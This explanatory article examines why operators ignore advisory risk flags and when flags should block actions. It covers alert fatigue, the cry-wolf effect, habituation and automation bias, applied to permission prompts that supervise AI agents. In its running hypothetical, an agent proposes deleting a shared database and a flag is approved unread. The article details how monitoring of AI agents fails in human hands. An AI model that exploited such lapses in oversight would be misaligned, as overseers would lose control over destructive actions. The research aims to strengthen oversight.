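# Why operators ignore advisory AI risk flags and when flags should have authority

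## What is an advisory flag, and what does it mean to give it authority?

An advisory flag is an automated warning to a person that something looks dangerous, and that person decides what to do. A blocking flag stops the action, and only someone with the authority to lift the block can let it proceed. Hospitals, airlines and computer-security teams have long worked with automated warnings, and the companies that build and use AI systems now rely on them too. Both kinds of flag have drawbacks, since people proceed despite a large share of advisory flags, and a mistaken blocking flag stops harmless work.

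In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by issuing its own commands) to free up storage space. The agent finds a database that looks abandoned and proposes to delete it, but two other teams still use it. Monitoring software detects a delete command aimed at shared data and raises a flag.

Suppose the company has chosen an advisory design. The command pauses, and the developer sees a warning that it will permanently delete a shared database, with a button to continue. The developer has approved forty such warnings since the morning, all for harmless commands, and approves this one too, which deletes the database.

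Now suppose the company has chosen a blocking design. The software raises the same flag on the same evidence, but the command does not run, and only the database's owner can release it. The data survives. A month later, the agent proposes to delete a database that really is abandoned. The software flags the command again, and the developer waits four days for an owner who is on holiday. This is a false block, a harmless action stopped by a blocking flag. Both designs detect risk equally well and differ only in whether a flag can stop a command.

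The developer in this case is the operator, the person who sees the flag and decides how to respond. In a hospital the operator is the prescriber, in a cockpit the pilot, and in a security team the analyst. The box with the button is a permission prompt, which is now a common way to supervise AI agents.

Flags about AI come in two kinds. A misbehaviour flag concerns an AI system doing something harmful or unauthorised, like the deletion above. A misuse flag concerns a person using an AI system to cause harm, for instance by asking a chatbot for help with an extortion scheme. The operator who receives a misuse flag is usually a trust-and-safety reviewer at the AI company. Mistakes affect different people in the two cases. Wrongly blocking an agent delays a task, while wrongly blocking a user can cut an innocent person off from a service.

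The longest experience with flags comes from hospital prescribing, aviation and computer security. Hospital alerts have been studied so much that *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) could review 22 existing systematic reviews of alerts to physicians. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a doctor who sees a drug warning wrote the prescription and knows why, whereas the developer is judging a command that a machine wrote.

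### Ten levels between advice and control

Advice and control are the two ends of a range. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives Sheridan's later, simplified version. The table below puts the simplified version in plain words and applies it to one machine action, stopping the agent's delete command.

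| Level | What the machine does | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The developer reads every command unaided |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | A screen lists run, edit, postpone and stop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only postpone and stop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends stopping |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The software stops the command once the developer agrees |
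| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The software stops the command after 30 seconds unless the developer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The command stops and the developer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The command stops and the developer must ask why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The command stops, perhaps without any notice |
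| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The command stops whatever the developer does |

Level 4 is the highest level at which the machine only advises. At level 5 it can act, but only if the person approves. Inagaki places the limit of final human authority between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 a person who does not respond, whether busy, absent or undecided, has in effect agreed. From level 7 upwards the machine acts alone, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Collision warnings in airliners are at level 4, while some combat aircraft have a level 6 system that takes over if the pilot does not respond to a warning.

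What happens when nobody responds to a flag matters as much as who makes the final decision. The permission prompt in the invented case holds the command until the developer replies, whereas a banner with the same wording could scroll past while the deletion ran. Both are advisory, but only the prompt saves the database if the developer is at lunch. Hospital terms cover part of this range. A soft stop is a warning that the prescriber can click away, and a hard stop is one that the person who triggered it cannot get past.

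The scale accounts for only one human, but a blocking flag can involve more than one. For the developer, the blocking design works like level 7, because the command stops and a notice follows. However, a colleague who owns the database can undo the stop. A description of a flag's authority therefore needs to include both its level on the scale and who may reverse it.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the process the machine influences. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. An advisory flag does most of the acquiring and analysing and leaves the last step to a person, but its designers have still decided what that person sees. Inagaki describes how, if an engine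 catches fire during takeoff, an airliner's fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet. The pilots keep full control throughout, but the bell doesn't alert them to a fire that the sensors have already detected.

The best level of authority can depend on what is measured, and it can change within seconds. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, run at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, which asks for approval first, was best on neither measure, though such results depend on the reliability figures used in the simulation. In Inagaki's mathematical analysis of engine failure during takeoff, the pilot should decide whether to abort while the aircraft is far below the speed at which it must commit to flying, but the computer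 should decide if the aircraft is almost at that speed and the pilot may hesitate over whether the alert is true.

By contrast, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, advises that automation should do no more than suggest an option when uncertainty and risk are greater. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the FAA is worried about machines taking risky actions on poor information, and stopping a deletion is usually the cautious course, since the agent can run the command again tomorrow. But stopping a drug that a patient needs within the hour is itself risky. So a blocking flag is easiest to defend when wrongly stopping an action does little harm but wrongly allowing it does permanent harm. Even then, the case for blocking depends a good deal on how often the flag is wrong.

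### Four outcomes, and the share of flags that are correct

A flag that is either raised or not has four possible outcomes. In a dangerous case, raising the flag is a hit and not raising it is a miss. In a harmless case, raising it is a false alarm and not raising it is correct. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with separating signals from noise, uses the counts of these outcomes to calculate several rates, and people often confuse the rates with one another.

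The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both describe the detector. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous before any flag goes up, and it describes the world in which the detector works. An operator looking at a flag needs a fourth figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. It follows from the other three by Bayes' rule:

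positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that 1 agent command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitoring software has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Over 100,000 commands the counts are these:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 99 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,098 |
| No flag | 1 miss | 98,901 correct silences | 98,902 |
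| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 flags, 99 are correct, or about 9%. The formula gives the same answer: 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09. A detector that is right 99% of the time on both dangerous and harmless commands still produces about ten false alarms for every correct flag, because harmless commands are so much more common.

Even a perfect hit rate would raise this figure only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, as would using the same detector in a setting where 1 command in 100 is dangerous. In practice, designers cannot improve one rate without worsening the other, because a more sensitive threshold catches more of the dangerous cases but also flags more of the harmless ones. The FAA standard warns that a system built to avoid misses at all costs is likely to raise frequent false alarms, and that users tend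 to ignore or switch off alarms that are seldom true.

Few people do this calculation in their heads. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested whether doing it for them helps. Sixty students steered a drifting circle with a joystick while an imperfect detector scanned photographs for a person. To check the photographs themselves, they had to leave the steering task. One group learned the detector's hit rate (how often it raised an alarm when a person was there) and how often it stayed silent when no one was there. A second group learned how often its alarms and its silences were right, and a third learned only its overall success rate. With the weaker of two detectors, silence was right 92% of the time. Students who knew that figure left the photographs unchecked in 84% of silent trials, compared with 38% for students who knew the hit rate, and earned higher combined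 scores across both detectors.

However, the type of information made no significant difference to how often students acted on an alarm without checking it. Some students found the steering dull and preferred to look at the photographs. Threats were present in 30% of trials, far more often than in most real monitoring.

A flag with a low predictive value can still be worth checking. If one flagged deletion in eleven would destroy a shared database, it is worth spending ten seconds reading before approving each one. Whether 9% is good enough depends on how much harm a miss would do and how long a check takes.

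### Overrides, alert fatigue and automation bias

An override is an operator's decision to proceed against a flag. It is appropriate if the flag was wrong or irrelevant, and harmful if the flag was right about the danger. Override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, but a high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because many of those overrides may be appropriate.

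The counts above show why that is a mistake. An operator with perfect judgement would override all 999 false alarms and none of the 99 hits, for an override rate of 91%. An operator who overrode flags at random, without reading any, could have the same rate but would let through about 90 of the 99 dangerous commands. To tell the two operators apart, someone has to check which flags were correct.

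*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a review in which hospital researchers checked 382 drug alerts against patients' records. Only 28 of the alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers expected alerts that physicians often overrode to be less relevant, and they chose 20 drugs with such alerts, so the relevant share across the whole system is probably higher. But a physician who overrode nine in ten of the alerts for those 20 drugs could have been right nearly every time.

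Reviewing whether overrides were appropriate takes work. In the studies collected in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), teams of physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert and checked the prescribers' stated reasons against charts and guidelines. An acceptable reason might be that the patient had already tolerated the drug. Researchers more often report the override rate, which is easier to measure. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported override rates and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

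Even a careful review doesn't show how much attention the operator paid, because reviewers assess only the decision. The developer's first forty approvals were all appropriate overrides, since the commands were harmless. The forty-first command was harmful, and the developer may have approved it in exactly the same way as the others.

Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many of them. People use the term much more often than they measure the effect. Only one of the 22 reviews gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose measuring a sustained drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Its advantage is that an operator who has always correctly overridden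 91% of flags would not count as fatigued.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, object to relying on behaviour alone. They interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and concluded that fatigue is a mental state, which override rates and response times capture poorly. Some doctors found an alert useful even when they dismissed it quickly, because it had prompted a thought. A quick dismissal could mean that the doctor recognised a familiar message, while a slow one could mean careful reading or difficulty understanding the text. The interviews show that the same click can have different causes, though 20 are too few to show how common each cause is. The behavioural definition is still more useful for judging whether a flag protects anyone, since a fatigued doctor who responds correctly still catches the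 danger.

Automation bias is the opposite error, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to take its silence as proof that all is well. The FAA standard divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person accepts an automated decision without checking it or despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where a person fails to notice a problem that the automation did not report. The developer would make an error of commission by canceling a needed cleanup because a mistaken flag recommended it, and an error of omission by letting a disastrous command run unread because no flag appeared. The table of counts suggests how easily a habit of trusting silence could form, since 98,901 of the 98,902 silences were correct.

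Better detectors may shift operators from ignoring flags towards accepting them automatically. Newton and colleagues suggest that doctors could come to treat AI-based alerts this way because the alerts would usually be right. As far as the researchers know, none of the doctors they interviewed had used such an alert, so this is still a conjecture.

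## Why do people stop responding to warnings?

The term "alert fatigue" describes a fall in appropriate responses but doesn't explain it. The developer who let an agent delete a shared database after forty harmless warnings may have learned that such warnings are nearly always wrong. The forty-first warning may have looked so familiar that the developer no longer took it in, or the developer may have read it and missed the one detail that mattered. A proper check may also have taken more effort than it was worth to the developer. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Psychologists have tested most of them, largely in laboratory tasks with students.

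### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect, the subject of a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms to deal with while they worked on other tasks, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to every alarm or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) also reported probability matching in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

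Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25% of alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all makes the right decision 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 25% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 for true alarms answered, plus 0.75 × 0.75 for false alarms ignored), and still misses three-quarters of the dangers. The best policy here is to answer every alarm if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and to answer none if the two are equally bad.

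Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with a total of 256 students on a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light when it judged one faulty, while the students also did mental arithmetic to order supplies. The system always had an 80% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. After practising, students saw the exact counts of correct and false alarms. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

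In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those at the two most accurate settings responded to nearly all. At the less accurate settings, the averages looked like probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all. A team's overall override rate could hide the same kind of split.

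In the second experiment, 80 students could check each alarm against an image that always showed whether it was right, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. Even when only one alarm in ten was right, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nine in ten. They made the right decision on 98% of those alarms, compared with 82% when alarms were right 70% of the time, because they more often accepted the more reliable alarms without checking them. But checking slowed their other work. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

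Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. Lengthening a check to about 14 seconds made little difference. Adding a third task mattered more, and students with the least accurate alarms again ignored most of them. Checking was still the most common response among students whose alarms were right 30% of the time. So people can cope with frequent false alarms if they have the means and time to check them. A permission prompt that listed the database's recent users would give the developer that kind of check.

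The sessions lasted less than half an hour, and about 5% of containers were faulty even in the condition with the least accurate alarms. Results outside this kind of laboratory task are less consistent. Air traffic controllers showed little cry-wolf effect in a study of their real alerts. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) found that people in simulated driving scenes ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable. The share of true alarms matters a good deal, but it doesn't determine by itself how people respond.

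### What false alarms and misses do to trust

An alarm system also affects what people do when it gives no alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A developer complies by stopping a command because it was flagged, and relies on the system by letting unflagged commands run without reading them.

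In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because they lower the share of alarms that are correct. Misses should reduce reliance, because they lower the share of silences that are correct, and the operator should then spend more time watching the raw data and less on other work. An ideally rational operator would keep the two responses separate, and would still completely trust the silence of a detector that often raises false alarms but never misses a danger.

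Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and a second had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures, so it was wrong as often as the third group's.

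Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, so they were probably slower because they checked the gauge first.

False alarms also reduced reliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They seem to have kept watching the gauge when they didn't need to. They also judged failures less accurately than students with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms could lower trust in the whole system because they are obvious and annoying, while a person may never notice a miss.

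Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Their students trusted the green light whenever it was usually right, regardless of how many false alarms they had seen. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. Steering error can reveal a brief glance at a gauge, while the chemical-plant experiments counted clicks. At least in some tasks, then, lowering a detector's threshold to catch more dangers may slow operators' responses to true flags and distract them between flags.

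### Habituation to a familiar message

Habituation means responding less to something after encountering it repeatedly. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can happen even when every warning is correct. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it, and the person involuntarily pays less attention to later warnings that match the model.

In a brain-imaging study, *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found that activity in the brain's visual-processing centres dropped sharply as people saw the same images again. The drop occurred with both ordinary software images and security warnings, but it was larger for the warnings. The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works rather than a result of laziness or carelessness.

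In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured how people's responses to repeated warnings changed over five days. Each day, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at 260 images, including security warnings shown four times a day. Some warnings always looked the same, while others varied, with a red background, a warning symbol or a short animation. Brain responses weakened with repetition, and the average number of places where people's eyes rested on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The varied warnings held attention better.

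Attention measured in a scanner may not predict behaviour, so the same researchers ran a three-week field experiment on students' own phones. They built an app store and asked the students to install and rank three apps each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. A quiz confirmed that the students knew which permissions to reject.

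The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw about five permission warnings a day, far fewer than in the scanner. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

Habituation may not account for the whole decline. The apps were in fact safe, so students who broke the rule suffered no harm and could have learned that the warnings didn't matter. They also had to install three apps a day to finish the task. But these conditions were the same for both groups, and Vance and colleagues assigned students to the two designs at random, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that an unchanging appearance itself makes people heed warnings less. The remaining 11-point fall, among students with changing warnings, could have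 any of these causes.

People can also miss new content in a warning that looks familiar. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. This is a serious problem for permission prompts, which usually show a different command in the same box each time. Changing the design helps, but someone has to keep supplying new designs. The field experiment introduced new ones every four days, and no participant used them for more than three weeks.

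### Rare dangers are easy to miss

An operator who reads every flag can still miss the dangerous one. People miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in visual search in 2005. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies also found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

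The effect can be very large. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the gap is still worrying because real targets can also be rare. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

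In these tasks the image stays in view until the person moves on, so people don't miss targets because they disappear too quickly. Researchers have proposed that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before identifying a target, or have their eyes drawn less to its features. The same could happen with a permission prompt, which also waits for an answer. The developer may approve the command before reading as far as the name of the shared database.

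Becker and colleagues list experiments that failed to remove the effect by forcing people to wait before answering, filming them as they searched, or showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. They had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of trials, and then added 50 trials that gave feedback and contained a T either half the time or every time. The students then found more of the real Ts, with almost no increase in false alarms.

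However, when students searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that the planted trials drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items but did not make them inspect more items overall. Airport screening software already inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. A company could similarly plant test commands among its agent's requests, but these results suggest that planting fake deletion commands would do little to help a developer notice a leaked password.

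Flags reduce the problem because dangerous commands are more common among flagged commands than among all commands. In the earlier worked example, about 9% of flagged commands were dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all commands. But 9% is close to the 10% rate at which the students in the Ts and Ls experiment could still have done better.

### When ignoring a flag pays

Incentives can also lead operators to ignore flags they have noticed and understood. Responding takes time now, while the harm is unlikely, may come much later and may fall on someone else.

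A simple calculation shows when the operator's interests and the organisation's diverge. Let *p* be the positive predictive value of the flag, *c* the cost of checking it, and *h* the harm that a check prevents if the flag is correct. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*

or, put differently, if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *h*. The developer and the company may agree on *p* and *c* but have very different values of *h*.

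Suppose a proper check takes five minutes because the developer has to ask other teams whether they use the database. If the database were lost, those teams would lose 200 hours of work, while the developer would spend only 30 minutes explaining and apologizing. With a predictive value of 9%, a check saves the company 18 hours on average but saves the developer only 2.7 minutes, which is less than the five minutes it takes.

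On these figures, checking a flag is worthwhile for the developer only if at least 17% of flags are correct (5 ÷ 30), but it is worthwhile for the company if just 0.04% are (5 ÷ 12,000). Between those two rates, ignoring the flag is rational for the developer but bad for the company. Below 0.04%, checking is worthwhile for neither, and the company should stop showing the flag.

A quicker check can close the gap. If the prompt listed the database's recent users and cut the check to one minute, the developer's threshold would fall to 3.3%, so checking a flag with a 9% predictive value would be in the developer's own interest. The company could also raise the developer's stake in the outcome, but people may then avoid useful work or hide their mistakes.

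Experience does little to correct developers' habit of ignoring flags. If only 9% of flags are correct, a developer who ignores ten in a row has about a 39% chance of ignoring only false ones (0.91^10). Many developers would therefore conclude that ignoring flags does no harm. Even those who had ignored a correct flag might never learn of the damage if it appeared months later or in another department.

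In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students who couldn't check alarms earned the most points by ignoring them all whenever fewer than half were right. Ignoring them also freed time for the students' other task. The researchers call such behaviour rational, "albeit not with respect to safety". For dangerous workplaces where operators can't verify an alarm, they recommend clear, binding orders on how to respond, which take the decision away from the operator.

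However, people don't simply maximise their pay. When the same researchers let students check alarms, the students tried hard to avoid misses, even though a miss and a false alarm lost them the same number of points. They may have been imagining the consequences in a real chemical plant. People in an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer also checked more often when they thought the situation was riskier, especially if the system was prone to false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards did help people detect rare targets, but that how often a target appeared had a stronger influence when the two conflicted.

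The incentive explanation has less direct evidence than the others. The students in the chemical-plant study faced the consequences of their own mistakes, so their behaviour cannot show how people respond when a missed alarm hurts someone else. Incentives plausibly contribute to overrides in workplaces where staff are judged on speed and other people suffer from the errors, but how much they contribute is uncertain.

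### Is it really fatigue?

Tiredness, the everyday meaning of fatigue, cannot explain most of these results. In the second chemical-plant experiment, students ignored fewer alarms in the second half of the session than in the first. The brain-imaging study included new images every day to distinguish a general loss of attention from a weaker response to repeated images. The overnight recovery in that study could have come from sleep or from time away from the warnings. Tiredness may well matter at the end of a twelve-hour shift, but half-hour sessions provide little evidence about that.

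Another common explanation is that people receive too many alerts. In the chemical-plant experiments, a higher base rate made alarms both more frequent and more accurate. The detector's hit and false-alarm rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at the least accurate setting and about 73 at the most accurate. The students who saw the most alarms responded to the largest share of them, so within that range at least, accuracy mattered far more than the number of alarms.

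Frequent notifications could still do harm indirectly, if habituation to them carries over to rare security warnings. A developer could then be habituated to a warning before ever seeing it. *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, examines whether this happens. In an earlier laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. This fits the idea, but people's later explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence.

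Repeating the same alert has a clearer effect, as the phone experiment showed, and hospital data on repeated alerts allow a further test. Low accuracy also has a clear effect when operators can't easily check whether an alert is correct. These causes are hard to separate in real workplaces because a detector that looks for rare dangers produces many alerts, most of them false and many of them alike. For example, developers' scrutiny of an AI agent's requests can decline within a single coding session, but time at work, the number of prompts and the number of repeats all rise together.

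An organisation can look for the reason operators stop responding by comparing their responses to alerts that differ in only one respect. It might compare new and repeated alerts at the same hour of the shift, or accurate and inaccurate alerts that look the same. The table pairs each response pattern with a remedy.

| Appropriate responses fall with | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
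| Hours worked, even when alerts are few | Tiredness | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Total notifications of all kinds | Competing demands, or habituation that carries over | Fewer routine notices, and a distinct design for dangerous cases |
| Repeats of the same alert | Habituation | Fewer repeats, and a changing appearance |
| A low share of correct alerts | Cry-wolf effect | A more accurate detector, or a quick way to check |
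| Rarity of real danger, even when operators look | Low-prevalence effect | Planted test cases that resemble the real danger |
| The time each check takes, when others bear the harm | Incentives | Cheaper checks, or a decision-maker with more at stake |

Making flags more noticeable can make the problem worse when most of them are false. If 91% of flags are false, a striking new design may make the developer read the next few more carefully, but most of those will be false too, and the developer will have new evidence that reading flags is a waste of time.

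## Why do the same people also trust the machine too much?

The developer in the deletion case ignored a correct warning, but that same morning had probably let hundreds of unflagged commands run unread, assuming the software would flag anything dangerous. Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

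### Pilots, students and a false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 professional pilots in a simulator whose automation sometimes made mistakes without warning. The pilots could have spotted these mistakes on their displays, but they missed about 55% of them. The simulator also showed a false engine-fire message while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although the pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough on its own. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

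No group in that experiment flew without automation, so it cannot show how many mistakes the automation caused. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without a computer aid that told them when to respond, using 80 students who monitored gauges in a simple flight task. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

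In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), experienced pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft also made worse decisions with a faulty aid than with none. They followed this pattern even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice was wrong. When the advice was correct, it improved their decisions.

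### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both errors mainly by attention. A busy operator shifts attention away from tasks the machine seems to handle well. By checking less often, the operator has fewer chances to notice the machine's mistakes, so becomes more confident in it and checks even less. In the studies they reviewed, both experts and beginners made these errors, and training and instructions did not reliably prevent them.

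Experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch summarise, fit this account. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who accepted it had not checked every reading they needed to verify it. The habit of skipping readings was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

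But looking at the right readings doesn't always prevent an error of commission. In their own experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found signs that some people see contradictory readings and discount them, while others look at the readings without taking them in. A permission prompt that made the developer open a list of the database's users would therefore prevent some of these errors but not all.

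People overtrust a machine more when it performs steadily. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. They detected about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. A visible failure can reduce some of this overtrust. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that failures changed people's trust and checking more than a run of correct advice did.

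The evidence is mixed on whether people check less as the machine takes over more of the work. In the icing study, wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the ice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, by contrast, found automation bias with all three of their aids, from one that only diagnosed faults to one that also carried out the repair once the operator agreed. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, people checked diagnoses for longer when the machine would act unless they vetoed it, though the veto period may have given them more time to check.

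### Wrong advice from AI

The best-known medical experiment, from 2023, predates the widespread use of language models in clinics. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design.

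| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table overstates the harm, however, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept.

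Trials with language models have since found similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

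That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The gap could be larger among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. This trial also had no group without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows why it matters to compare doctors' decisions with and without AI advice. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The assistant raised the share of cases in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave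 the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. But doctors who could not see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard and people and machines can make the same mistake. Automation bias could therefore explain at most 17 percentage points of the agreement, and with so few cases even that difference could be chance. One of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

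### Does expertise protect people?

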